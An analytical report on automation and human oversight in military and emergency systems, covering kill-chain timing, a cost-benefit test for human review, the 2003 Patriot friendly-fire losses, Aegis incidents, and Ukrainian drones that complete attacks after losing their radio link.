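# Autonomous AI in defence and critical public services: speed, resilience and human oversight under contested conditions

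## The time between sensing and acting, and where human review fits

Armed forces, network defenders and emergency services have limited time to notice an event such as a missile launch, an intrusion or an earthquake, work out what it is and respond. All of them now use software for part of that work. Some of it only sorts incoming reports, while some recommends strikes, steers drones into their targets or sends out public warnings that nobody has checked.

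They do this partly to save time and partly to keep working when communications fail, whether because an opponent attacks the links or because a disaster brings down the masts and cables. Both gains tend to leave people less time to check what the machine proposes or does, and in some cases no chance to check it at all.

According to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), the United States had already deployed the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems in the 1980s with rule-based software that could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators switched that mode on. More recently, AI has spread into slower work, such as choosing targets and writing plans. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that AI tools can cut processes from hours or days to seconds, and that humans will always make the final decisions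 on what to shoot. Whether both claims can hold depends on how much of that time people spent reviewing information and making decisions.

### Where the time goes

The sensing-to-acting interval is the time from first detecting an event to carrying out the response. It has five parts. Detection occurs when a sensor registers something. Transmission carries the signal to the people or software that will interpret it. In processing, analysts or software identify and locate the object, and usually propose a response. In human review, a person approves, changes or rejects the proposal. Execution is the response itself, such as the flight of an interceptor or the closing of a network port. The parts need not follow a strict sequence. Transmission in particular tends to recur, since the proposal has to reach the reviewer and the approval has to reach the weapon.

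*It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) describes a US strike during the invasion of Iraq. At about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003, someone supposedly spotted Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. The US military re-routed a B-1 bomber at 2:48, and by 3 p.m. there was a large crater at the target. About 48 minutes passed before the bomber changed course, and the flight and bombing took at most 12 more, so a faster aircraft could have saved only some of those 12. A short interval also does not show that the target was right. Saddam survived, and US soldiers captured him that December.

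Benitez does not divide up the 48 minutes, but a hypothetical split shows how automation affects review. Suppose processing took 30 of them and review took 18. If software then did the processing almost instantly, the whole interval would fall from 60 minutes to about 30, and review, still 18 minutes long, would go from 30% of it to about 60%. Review could then come under pressure even if nobody intended to weaken it, because it would be the largest remaining delay that a commander could reduce.

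Strikes planned in advance take much longer to prepare. US air staffs write a daily order that assigns aircraft their missions for a 24-hour period, and each order takes 72 hours to produce. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco put the time from headquarters guidance to a strike at three or four days, even when everything works. Staff have to match targets to weapons, weapons to aircraft and aircraft to crews, then find tankers and escorts for all of them, and they have done much of this coordination in spreadsheets and slides. One of the two authors watched the delay repeatedly frustrate General Tommy Franks, the US commander in 2003. They call the most time-consuming process in an operation the "pacing" process. That is the one worth speeding up, because processing radar data a few seconds faster doesn't help staff who are still reconciling spreadsheets.

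### The kill chain and the observe-orient-decide-act loop

For attacks, armed forces divide this interval into a sequence of steps called the kill chain, which the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* lists as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Finding means detecting something that may deserve attention, and fixing means establishing what and where it is, precisely enough to strike. Tracking means keeping sensors on it. If the sensors lose it, the staff may have to fix it again, or even find it again. In the "target" step, the staff choose the effect they want and the weapon to produce it, check the proposal against the no-strike list, the rules of engagement, the law of war and an estimate of collateral damage, and obtain approval. Engaging means confirming that the target is hostile and sending an order, which the weapon's operator has to receive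 and understand. Assessing means determining whether the strike had the desired effect.

Most of the review happens in the target step, which the Air Force warns can be the longest because it has so many requirements to satisfy. Its doctrine describes several ways to shorten the sequence, with quite different effects on review. Staff can run the checks while sensors are still tracking, which need not weaken the review. If the aircraft that detects a target also carries the weapon, the crew may be able to target and engage without a lengthy approval process, which removes some outside scrutiny. Commanders can also pass authority to aircrews, along with criteria that a target must meet before they release a weapon. This is a form of pre-authorisation, meaning approval given in advance for a class of actions within stated limits of place, time and target. Pre-authorisation moves human judgement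 earlier, when people have more time to think but know less about the particular case.

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot, described the same cycle more generally, dividing action in combat into observing, orienting (making sense of what one has observed), deciding and acting. Each action changes the situation, so the cycle starts again. The usual argument for speed is that the side that completes the cycle faster leaves the other responding to a situation that no longer exists. This assumes that the faster side has understood the situation correctly. A staff that has misidentified a building gains nothing by deciding sooner, and if the cycle is quick enough, it may act on the same mistake several times before an assessment comes back. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a military hope that AI will both accelerate and improve Boyd's cycle, but evidence that AI accelerates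 the cycle does not show that it improves it.

### Four sorts of machine

How much a person can usefully check depends on the type of system. Fixed automation follows rules that people wrote beforehand, such as taking a set action when a reading crosses a threshold. It can be quite sophisticated; early Tomahawk cruise missiles, for example, navigated by comparing stored maps with the terrain below them. Engineers can in principle examine every rule before the system is switched on, but they cannot foresee every situation in which a rule will apply.

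A decision-support system is software that gathers data and recommends actions but leaves the decision to a person. It may recommend a single target or a course of action, which is a military plan that sets out which forces do what, when and against what. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define such AI systems by six functions: taking in data of many kinds, generating information for a particular user, letting users build their own displays, automating the steps that carry out a decision, sharing a common picture, and exchanging data directly with other systems. In the US Army's Maven Smart System, for example, the software automates the steps after a decision by passing the target information and the fire order to the artillery unit once a person approves. The system is therefore advisory only until that approval, and the outcome depends on what happens before it.

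The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention by an operator. Lawyers disagree about exactly which weapons this definition covers, but it excludes many highly automated ones. For example, a missile can use terminal guidance, steering itself through the last part of its flight without a radio link, and still count as semi-autonomous if an operator chose the target.

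An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing its own information sources and tools. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* gives the example of planning a holiday, where a generative tool suggests the best time to visit Italy, while an agent goes on to book the flights, reserve the hotel and adjust the itinerary. These intermediate steps make human review difficult. An agent that drafts a plan may have made dozens of choices along the way, such as which database to query or which report to leave out, and the officer who approves the plan sees none of them unless the system records and displays them.

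The categories overlap in practice. An agent can sit inside a decision-support system, and an autonomous weapon may run largely on fixed rules.

### In, on and out of the loop

Officials and critics both use three phrases to describe the person's role. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves the specific action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and no person can intervene in time. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons in much this way, and added that supervision can be so limited that a human on the loop is effectively out of it. The Pentagon's category of "autonomous weapon system", by contrast, covers both supervised and unsupervised weapons, as Human Rights Watch (2013) noted.

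Whether a human is "in the loop" or "on the loop" depends on which process the loop describes. *Principles into Practice* gives the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile with its own radar. The pilot identifies a hostile aircraft and decides to launch, so there is a human in the loop for the launch decision. The missile then switches on its radar, picks up the aircraft and calculates the interception by itself, so there is no human in the loop for guidance. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) makes the same point about a car with adaptive cruise control, where the driver is in the loop for driving the car but on the loop for keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead.

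The quality of human review also matters. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, objects that phrases such as "human in the loop" set no minimum for what the person must know or be able to do, so somebody who presses "fire" whenever a red light comes on would count. He gives the example of C-RAM, a gun system that shoots down incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target but has only a short time before the gun automatically fires hundreds of rounds. A former operator said that this starts to reach the limit of what people can react to. Even a reviewer with minutes to spare may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough, which experimenters have tried to measure.

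DiNapoli concludes that the Pentagon should drop the language of the loop and ask for meaningful human control, established at several stages from design to use. His criticism is persuasive, but his replacement may not be easier to apply, because someone still has to define how much control is "meaningful". The phrases "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" can still describe a system if the writer states each time which action the loop covers, how long the person has and what that person can see.

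Commanders have deliberately been shifting people from approving each action to supervising the system. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then in charge of defending North American airspace, told a Senate hearing in 2020 that the armed forces had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop in order to decide at "the speed of relevance". He wanted to keep people for the key decisions that humans ethically have to make. Someone still has to decide in advance which decisions those are and how the software will recognise them.

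### Contested conditions, and why speed is not resilience

Conditions are contested when an opponent or a disaster is degrading communications, navigation, sensors or data during an operation. A jammer floods a radio frequency with noise so that the receiver cannot pick out the signal. Satellite navigation spoofing uses counterfeit signals to make the receiver compute the wrong position. Links can also break when a shell hits a mast or a flood damages a cable. The data may be false because an opponent has put out decoys or tampered with a database.

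Bad information is harder for a human reviewer to catch than lost information. An operator whose screen has gone blank knows that something is wrong, but one whose drone reports a plausible but false position may not. Human review adds little if the reviewer sees only what the machine sees. The 2023 Department of Defense directive lists degraded communications, jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of weapon failure, along with software errors and human mistakes. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, so a weapon that avoided them by never firing would not meet the standard.

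Designers have to decide in advance what an unmanned system will do if it loses its communications link. *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars*, an article in The Conversation, raised the question of whether Taranis, a British experimental drone, would circle and wait, fly home, or defend itself when attacked if its satellite link failed in combat. A 2012 US Department of Defense directive, since replaced, partly answered this question. It required designers to ensure that if a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform lost its link, it would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already chosen.

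Resilience is the ability to keep performing a task acceptably when links, sensors or parts of the system fail. It is separate from speed. A headquarters that sends all its sensor data to one distant computing centre may get answers in seconds, but it may get none if someone jams the satellite link. Field telephones and paper maps are slow but keep working. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) argues that AI compresses the cycle of sensing, analysis and response but adds dependence on the integrity of data and the soundness of models, which gives an adversary new targets. The paper is an opinion essay without measurements, but the mechanism is plausible enough. Terminal guidance, by contrast, makes an attack resilient to jamming, but a weapon that needs no radio link may also have no link through which a person could call it off.

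### Three illustrations

The numbers in these illustrations are invented, and chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

Suppose a radar detects a missile 60 km away, flying straight towards it at 1,200 metres a second. The missile will hit in 60,000 ÷ 1,200 = 50 seconds. The radar takes 10 seconds to establish a reliable track, and the interceptor needs 15 to reach the missile, so the crew have 25 seconds to decide. This assumes that the interceptor meets the missile at the moment of impact. If the crew want to hit it 6 km out, they have only 20 seconds. If jamming halves the detection range to 30 km, the missile will hit in 25 seconds, and tracking and interceptor flight take up all of that time. The crew can then either let the system fire automatically within limits that they set earlier, or accept that missiles of this kind will get through.

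Illustration 2 shows how faster software can shorten human review. The average time available per case is the number of reviewers times the minutes each has, divided by the number of cases. Ten reviewers facing 60 cases an hour have 10 × 60 ÷ 60 = 10 minutes for each. If faster software sends them 600 cases an hour, they have one minute. A human still approves every case, so the formal process is unchanged, but restoring the ten minutes would take 100 reviewers. A commander could instead give ten minutes to the 30 hardest cases, which leaves about 32 seconds for each of the other 570. But if the same software picks out the hard cases, the ones it gets wrong with high confidence will be among those reviewed for only 32 seconds.

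In Illustration 3, an action needs five approvals sent over a jammed link, and each gets through with probability 0.9, independently of the rest. All five arrive with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, so at least one fails 41% of the time. With two approvals, the failure rate would be 19%. Resending each lost message once would raise the chance per approval to 0.99 and cut the overall failure rate for five approvals to about 5%, but noticing the loss and resending would take time. These figures assume that losses are independent. If a single jammer blocks either all the messages or none, the failure rate is only 10%, but resending into the same jamming will not help.

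### When review is worth its delay

These sums show how review gets squeezed. They do not show when it is worth defending. A simple test for that compares the harm a reviewer prevents with what the reviewing costs. Take a machine that makes proposals, which a unit can either carry out at once or send to a reviewer first. Let e be the machine's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and H the harm that each error would do. Review then prevents e·c·H of harm per proposal, on average. It costs something too: the delay, which we can call D, and the good proposals that the reviewer wrongly throws out. If v is the share of correct proposals wrongly rejected and B is the value of each, that loss comes to (1−e)·v·B. Review pays when

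e·c·H > D + (1−e)·v·B

These figures are illustrative. If 5% of the system's proposed actions are wrong (e = 0.05), reviewers catch 60% of those (c = 0.6), and each wrong action causes 100 units of harm (H = 100), review prevents an average of 3 units of harm per proposed action. If reviewers also reject 2% of correct actions (v = 0.02), each worth 10 units of benefit (B = 10), those rejections lose an average of 0.19 units. Review is therefore worthwhile if the delay causes an average loss of less than 2.81 units. If time pressure reduces c to 0.1, review prevents only 0.5 units of harm, and the limit falls to 0.31. When c is below about 0.04, review does more harm than good even if it takes no time.

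A low c can be used to argue for removing the review step, because a hurried reviewer is not worth waiting for, or for giving the reviewer more time, because the 0.1 is a result of haste. More time raises both c and D, so it is sensible to extend the review until another minute would add as much harm from delay as it would prevent. In the missile example, the right amount of review may be zero. For a building that will still be standing tomorrow, D is close to zero, so there is very little reason to hurry the check.

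The error rate, e, is also a problem because people usually estimate it in tests, and contested conditions can change it. Cutting e to 0.01 lowers the limit on delay to about 0.40, so a more accurate machine does weaken the case for review. But if false data pushes e up to 0.2, the limit rises to 11.84, and the operators may not know that it has changed. H is the least reliable number. It is an average, which hides the rare error that kills many people. The unit that suffers from delay is also often not the one harmed by errors, so it has a reason to set D high and H low.

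The test also covers only one purpose of review, catching errors. DiNapoli cites a list of nine roles for the human by the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, including slowing the process down, protecting the dignity of those affected and being someone to hold accountable. Accountability might justify keeping a reviewer who catches very little, but DiNapoli illustrates the danger of doing so with a warship collision. In August 2017 the US destroyer John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. According to a later press account that DiNapoli quotes, none of the people responsible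 for developing or deploying that system had faced any known consequences.

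## Patriot air defence in 2003: automatic fire with seconds to decide

Patriot is a US Army system that defends troops and bases against aircraft, cruise missiles and short-range ballistic missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they protected. They also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Army had set the system up to fire quickly and taught its operators to trust it, which is relevant to both the successes and the errors.

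### What the battery does and what it leaves to the crew

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and a set of launchers. When the radar detects an object, the computer keeps a running record of its position, speed and course, called a track. It then classifies the track using the flight profile, any electronic emissions and the response to identification friend or foe (IFF). In IFF, the battery sends a coded radio signal, and a transponder in a friendly aircraft answers with the right code. An answer is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, since the transponder may have failed or the battery may lack the current codes.

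In semi-automatic mode, the computer picks out and ranks threats, but an operator "in the loop" must order each engagement, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), a study by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In automatic mode, the system fires at anything that meets set parameters unless an operator "on the loop" stops it. The difference matters most when the operator is unsure, because hesitating prevents a launch in semi-automatic mode but allows one in automatic mode.

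John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years when he wrote *Patriot Wars* (2017). One of the contractor's engineers had told him that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, which the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft also fly and mistakes are far more likely. Hawley's early studies found its algorithms "brittle", meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was that units should not use the automatic mode.

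The Army changed its mind after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic to engage Iraqi Scud missiles. By 2002, according to Kahn and colleagues, official Army guidance had made automatic engagement the default. Intercepting a ballistic missile involves too many steps in too little time for a person to take part in every one. The problem is worst in a saturation attack, when many missiles arrive together. If ten arrive within a minute, one operator has six seconds for each, before allowing for the interceptor's flight time. Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts that this kind of defence needs a high level of automation, and the Pentagon's later rules on autonomous weapons make an exception for it.

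Hawley's main complaint about the design is that operators had few opportunities to influence an engagement without turning off the automatic mode.

### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March (still the 22nd by the clock the investigators used), two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second, ZG710, had just begun its descent. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, coming directly towards the battery. The crew's system interrogated the track and got no IFF reply. The crew fired, and its missile killed ZG710's pilot and navigator instantly.

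The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF board of inquiry's findings. The board listed eight contributory factors, starting with the computer's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile. The criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on the many such missiles available worldwide. The Tornado met them as it descended towards its base. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

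Identification failed on both the aircraft and the battery. The Tornado's encrypted IFF, Mode 4, worked when ground crew checked it before engine start, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any interrogation during the mission. The most likely cause was a power supply failure, and some such failures gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery might still have identified the aircraft through Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes.

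The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, so it lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working on its own, regardless of how automated its software was. It thought a better picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. It also suspected that the missing links had made it harder to get the Mode 1 codes. If so, the wider airspace picture and the Mode 1 codes, which might seem to be independent safeguards, both depended on the delayed equipment.

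Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the computer would have reclassified the track as the flight path changed. The test for review in the previous section treated delay only as a disadvantage, but here delay would have allowed the system to correct its error. The crew could not have known that. They saw a symbol indicating that a missile was about to hit their radar, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

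A report in The Register (2004) quoted a description of "inexperienced US troops, heavily reliant on technology". The Ministry of Defence summary instead describes the crew as fully trained, but criticises their training for covering generic threats while neglecting specific Iraqi threats and false alarms. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command, which ran the war, had concluded that the crew fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but thought the rules too weak to protect friendly aircraft.

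Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* argues that automation and the speed of the action it prompted were probably enough on their own to cause the Tornado's loss. That seems too strong, since the board found that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement. The crew also launched the missile themselves. Kahn and colleagues likewise report that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. In those cases a human was formally in the loop, but their only evidence was the system's own symbol and the lack of a transponder reply.

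### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

In response to the loss of the Tornado, commanders had batteries keep their systems in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone brought a launcher back to ready. Hawley says commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before any engagement. The second friendly-fire loss happened under this arrangement.

On 2 April the system displayed a false ballistic missile track, later traced to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director, who was supervising several batteries from the battalion's command post, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare the launchers, but the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the order caused the first available launcher to fire. The Register reported that two Patriot missiles brought down an F/A-18C returning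 to the carrier Kitty Hawk. Its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died instantly.

Hawley believes the launch crew may never have known for certain what they had hit. PAC-3, the newest Patriot interceptor, destroys its target by colliding with it and switches on its own seeker as it gets close. There was no ballistic missile there, so the seeker found the F/A-18 instead. The official US summary of the war's Patriot engagements describes the event more simply, as a friendly aircraft classified as a ballistic missile. If Hawley is right, a perfect IFF reply might not have prevented the launch, because the track on the screen did not belong to an aircraft.

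Under the standby arrangement, nothing could fire until a person readied a launcher, but a careful officer also does this while still deciding whether to fire. Such a check keeps a human in the loop only if the person knows that the step they are taking is the approval. The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic or forgot it under pressure.

A US Army board recommended formally reprimanding the director for failing to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and attributed it to hindsight, because the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

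### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside advisers to the Pentagon, examined Patriot's record in the war and, in an unclassified summary, judged the missile defence "a substantial success". The board counted eight of the nine ballistic missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of those ballistic missiles caused damage or casualties among coalition forces.

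The benefit was real, but it is little evidence of how Patriot would have fared against a harder attack. Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information pointed out in *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003) that Patriot did not face the Scuds that had given it so much trouble in 1991, only slower missiles that were easier to hit, and that it could not cope with Iraq's low-flying cruise missiles. The Defense Science Board conceded that the ballistic missiles were relatively slow and did not break up in flight as Scuds had. But it added that their short range, and the wish to destroy possible chemical warheads at high altitude, still made them fairly demanding targets.

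During the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, which the board described as a 4,000-to-1 ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles. The two wrongful engagements amounted to roughly one per 20,000 sorties, but they were 18% of the 11 engagements. If Iraq had fired 900 ballistic missiles in the same period and everything else had stayed the same, the two errors would have made up about 0.2% of 902 engagements.

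Two events are too few for a reliable rate, but the arithmetic shows why an automatic mode can be sensible in one war and reckless in another. The error rate e in the earlier test for review depends on the mix of objects in the sky as well as on the machine. A saturation attack lowers e and makes delay more harmful, and both effects favour automatic fire. In Iraq the missiles came a few at a time among thousands of friendly flights, so the case for checking was much stronger.

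The board identified three shortfalls. First, Mode 4 had performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Second, Patriot, the Navy's ships and the airborne radar aircraft did not reliably share or match their tracks, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Third, Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to the war the crews were fighting. The board also counted a third friendly-fire incident, in which a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that the aircrew mistook for an enemy one.

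Most of the errors behind the three deaths did not help achieve the nine interceptions. The Tornado was shot down because it met the criteria for anti-radiation missiles. Tightening those criteria would not have prevented any of the nine interceptions, all of which were of ballistic missiles. The F/A-18 is a harder case, because the system fired on it in ballistic missile mode, which was also needed to stop real missiles. Even so, a clearer rule about what "ready" meant would have added very little delay.

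### What the Army changed

After the second loss, the US Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, took away their authority to fire, even in self-defence. Each engagement then needed specific Air Force approval. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this to be practical, and that the decision in effect removed Patriot from combat. There were no more missiles to shoot at, so the restriction was never tested. Similar limits were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

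The Army asked Hawley's laboratory to study how operators could stay alert. General Michael Vane, who commanded its air defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley had warned in an unpublished 1992 paper that the Army would have trouble with automation, and after the war a specialist on the investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong. Hawley thinks people are bad at watching a machine for hours and then intervening correctly within seconds, and that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. He is very well informed, but his earlier warning gives him a stake in this explanation.

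By his account, the Army came to accept that the system can be wrong. It added oversight of engagement decisions, taught trainees to question the computer's classifications and put incidents like those of 2003 into the training. But it did not make the training much longer, and it still moved operators on before they became truly proficient. In later operational tests, similar errors occurred when events did not follow the script.

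The RAF's commander recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado so that every IFF failure triggered a cockpit warning. The Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that it was implementing both recommendations.

Allied air defences still hit friendly aircraft. On 1 March 2026, during the US campaign against Iran, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters, according to a US Central Command statement quoted in Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*. All six crew members ejected and survived. Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) cites Congressional Research Service data that also list the three aircraft as friendly-fire losses. Neither account establishes which weapon fired or how automated it was, so the incident is not evidence about automatic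 engagement.

### The Aegis comparison

Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system for cruisers and destroyers, can also detect, identify and engage targets without human input. Kahn and colleagues compare it with Patriot to see what happens when two organisations use similar machines differently. They conclude that the Army built in a bias towards the system, while the Navy built in a bias towards the human operator.

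Aegis runs on rules set in advance, which the Navy calls doctrines. One sends identification friend or foe (IFF) queries automatically within a chosen area, another labels tracks as friend, unknown or hostile, and a third clears false tracks such as weather from the display. A crew can switch these on separately or together. Under Auto SM (for Standard Missile, the ship's interceptor), the computer identifies threats and the crew decides whether to fire. Auto-Special is a form of pre-authorisation in which Aegis fires by itself at threats that meet set parameters unless someone halts it. A commander might, for example, limit automatic fire to very fast, low tracks approaching from one direction and leave the rest to the crew.

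Several qualified sailors take part in identifying a track, and they can do it manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned them that the IFF equipment might be faulty, but it also required them to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct reply came. The Patriot crew made much the same inference about the Tornado.

The Navy's approach did not prevent a far worse disaster in July 1988, when the cruiser Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and its crew had been warned of a possible attack. Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew misread or disregarded this and reported a military aircraft descending. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made a different error, because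 they believed incorrect information from their system.

Organisation and training seem to explain what kinds of errors occur better than how often they occur. With so few incidents, and no count of the aircraft that each system tracked safely, nobody can say which service's approach is safer. Differences between the systems also complicate the comparison. Aegis lets a crew automate some functions and not others, while Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as close to all or nothing. A ship's combat centre also has more people to question a track than a lone battery has.

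*Machine Failing* (2024) instead traces such accidents to the way armed forces buy and develop software. It covers the Vincennes and the 2003 Patriot losses, and cites an earlier Patriot failure in which the computer lost precision after running too long. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to go so long without a reboot. Better crew training would not have fixed that. This explanation fits the over-broad missile criteria of 2003 well, and better than it fits the misunderstood order to ready the launchers.

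A more recent Aegis incident tests the claim about organisation. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18F jets that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing drones and cruise missiles at the ships, and the Gettysburg had mistaken the first jet for one of those missiles. Its crew ejected shortly before the jet was hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the investigation, released by the Navy in December 2025, found the incident entirely avoidable.

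Much of what went wrong resembles the failures in Kuwait in 2003. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes repeated IFF faults, which the sailors on watch did not know about, and a degraded data link to other units. A radar aircraft overhead was having radar problems, and sailors on the cruiser missed or ignored calls to cease fire. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. In its own summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy blamed a lack of joint training, cohesion across the group and "forceful backup", meaning sailors speaking up when they think something is wrong.

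In this case a captain in a service that prefers human judgement decided to fire, so removing the Army's habit of trusting the machine would not have been enough. Reviewers in both services failed when identification signals were missing, links to other units were poor and they had good reason to fear an incoming missile. Working equipment could have helped, as could training, particularly in recognising when the system's information was incomplete. A senior officer told TWZ that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies, and another said that the IFF fault was not limited to cruisers.

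The investigators still held the captain responsible, calling his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose. They also wrote that action at multiple levels could have prevented the shootdown. The Navy replaced him little more than a month later, but it blacked out the names of those responsible and any punishments in the published report.

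## Ukrainian drones that finish an attack after losing their radio link

An FPV (first-person-view) drone is a small aircraft, usually with four propellers, that a pilot steers by watching live video from its camera. Ukraine and Russia build millions of them a year and load many with explosives to crash into vehicles, trenches and people. The pilot needs one radio signal to send commands to the drone and another to receive the video. An FPV pilot may have much more time to decide than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, who had only about a minute, but unlike that crew, the pilot may lose control of the weapon.

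### How jamming defeats a pilot

Jamming can cut off the pilot's commands, the video or both. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar's 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes how Russian units use jamming, based on dozens of interviews with military officials and manufacturers. Portable jammers protect an area of roughly 200 to 300 metres around a valuable asset, while larger ones disrupt much wider areas. Ukrainian jammers sometimes cut off Ukrainian drones too. Hills and buildings can also block the signal, so a pilot may lose the link to a drone flying low towards its target even without enemy action.

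The portable jammers take effect while the pilot is aiming. At an illustrative speed of 90 km/h (25 metres a second), a drone crosses the last 250 metres in 10 seconds. Even a working link can have a delay of two to three seconds, according to Bondar's interviewees, and a lorry travelling at 40 km/h moves 22 to 33 metres in that time.

### From lock-on to impact

CSIS describes VGI-9, an on-board terminal guidance system that manufacturers called one of the most widely used. The pilot enters a PIN before the mission, so that an enemy who captures the drone cannot use its targeting function. During the flight to the target area, the screen shows signal strength relative to noise. If jamming begins, the pilot can switch on a cruise mode that holds height, speed and direction until the drone leaves the jammed area.

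The pilot then looks for a target on the video, confirms it by eye and activates the lock, and the software steers the drone towards the selected point. The pilot can still adjust the path slightly while the radio works, for example towards thinner armour. If the link drops, the drone continues without the pilot.

The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a module of this kind, which has a camera and a small computer. The module cost about $50 to $100 in 2025. One algorithm follows the target in the image, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps updating the target's outline. Simpler trackers follow a patch of pixels, which they can lose when a vehicle drives into shadow. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compares the basic technique to the focus tracking that decent cameras have had for years.

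VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes an attack near Borysivka, a Russian-held village on the border. A Russian drone crew appeared to be using abandoned warehouses there. Two Ukrainian pilots attacked with ordinary drones, but jamming brought both down. A third pilot, known as Lipa, flew a Bumblebee, a quadcopter with terminal guidance. His navigator checked the video against a digital map and confirmed the target, and Lipa locked on and handed control to the drone. It lost contact with him near the ground but still hit the warehouse's outer wall, while another drone filmed it. It was unclear whether the explosion had hurt anyone, though Lipa expected the Russian crew to move.

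A human was in the loop for the decision to attack the warehouse, but not for the last part of the dive.

### Drones that choose their own targets

With terminal guidance, a person picks the drone's target. A more autonomous drone searches an area and picks the target itself, using software that recognises certain classes of object. News reports often call both "AI drones", but the evidence for each is very different.

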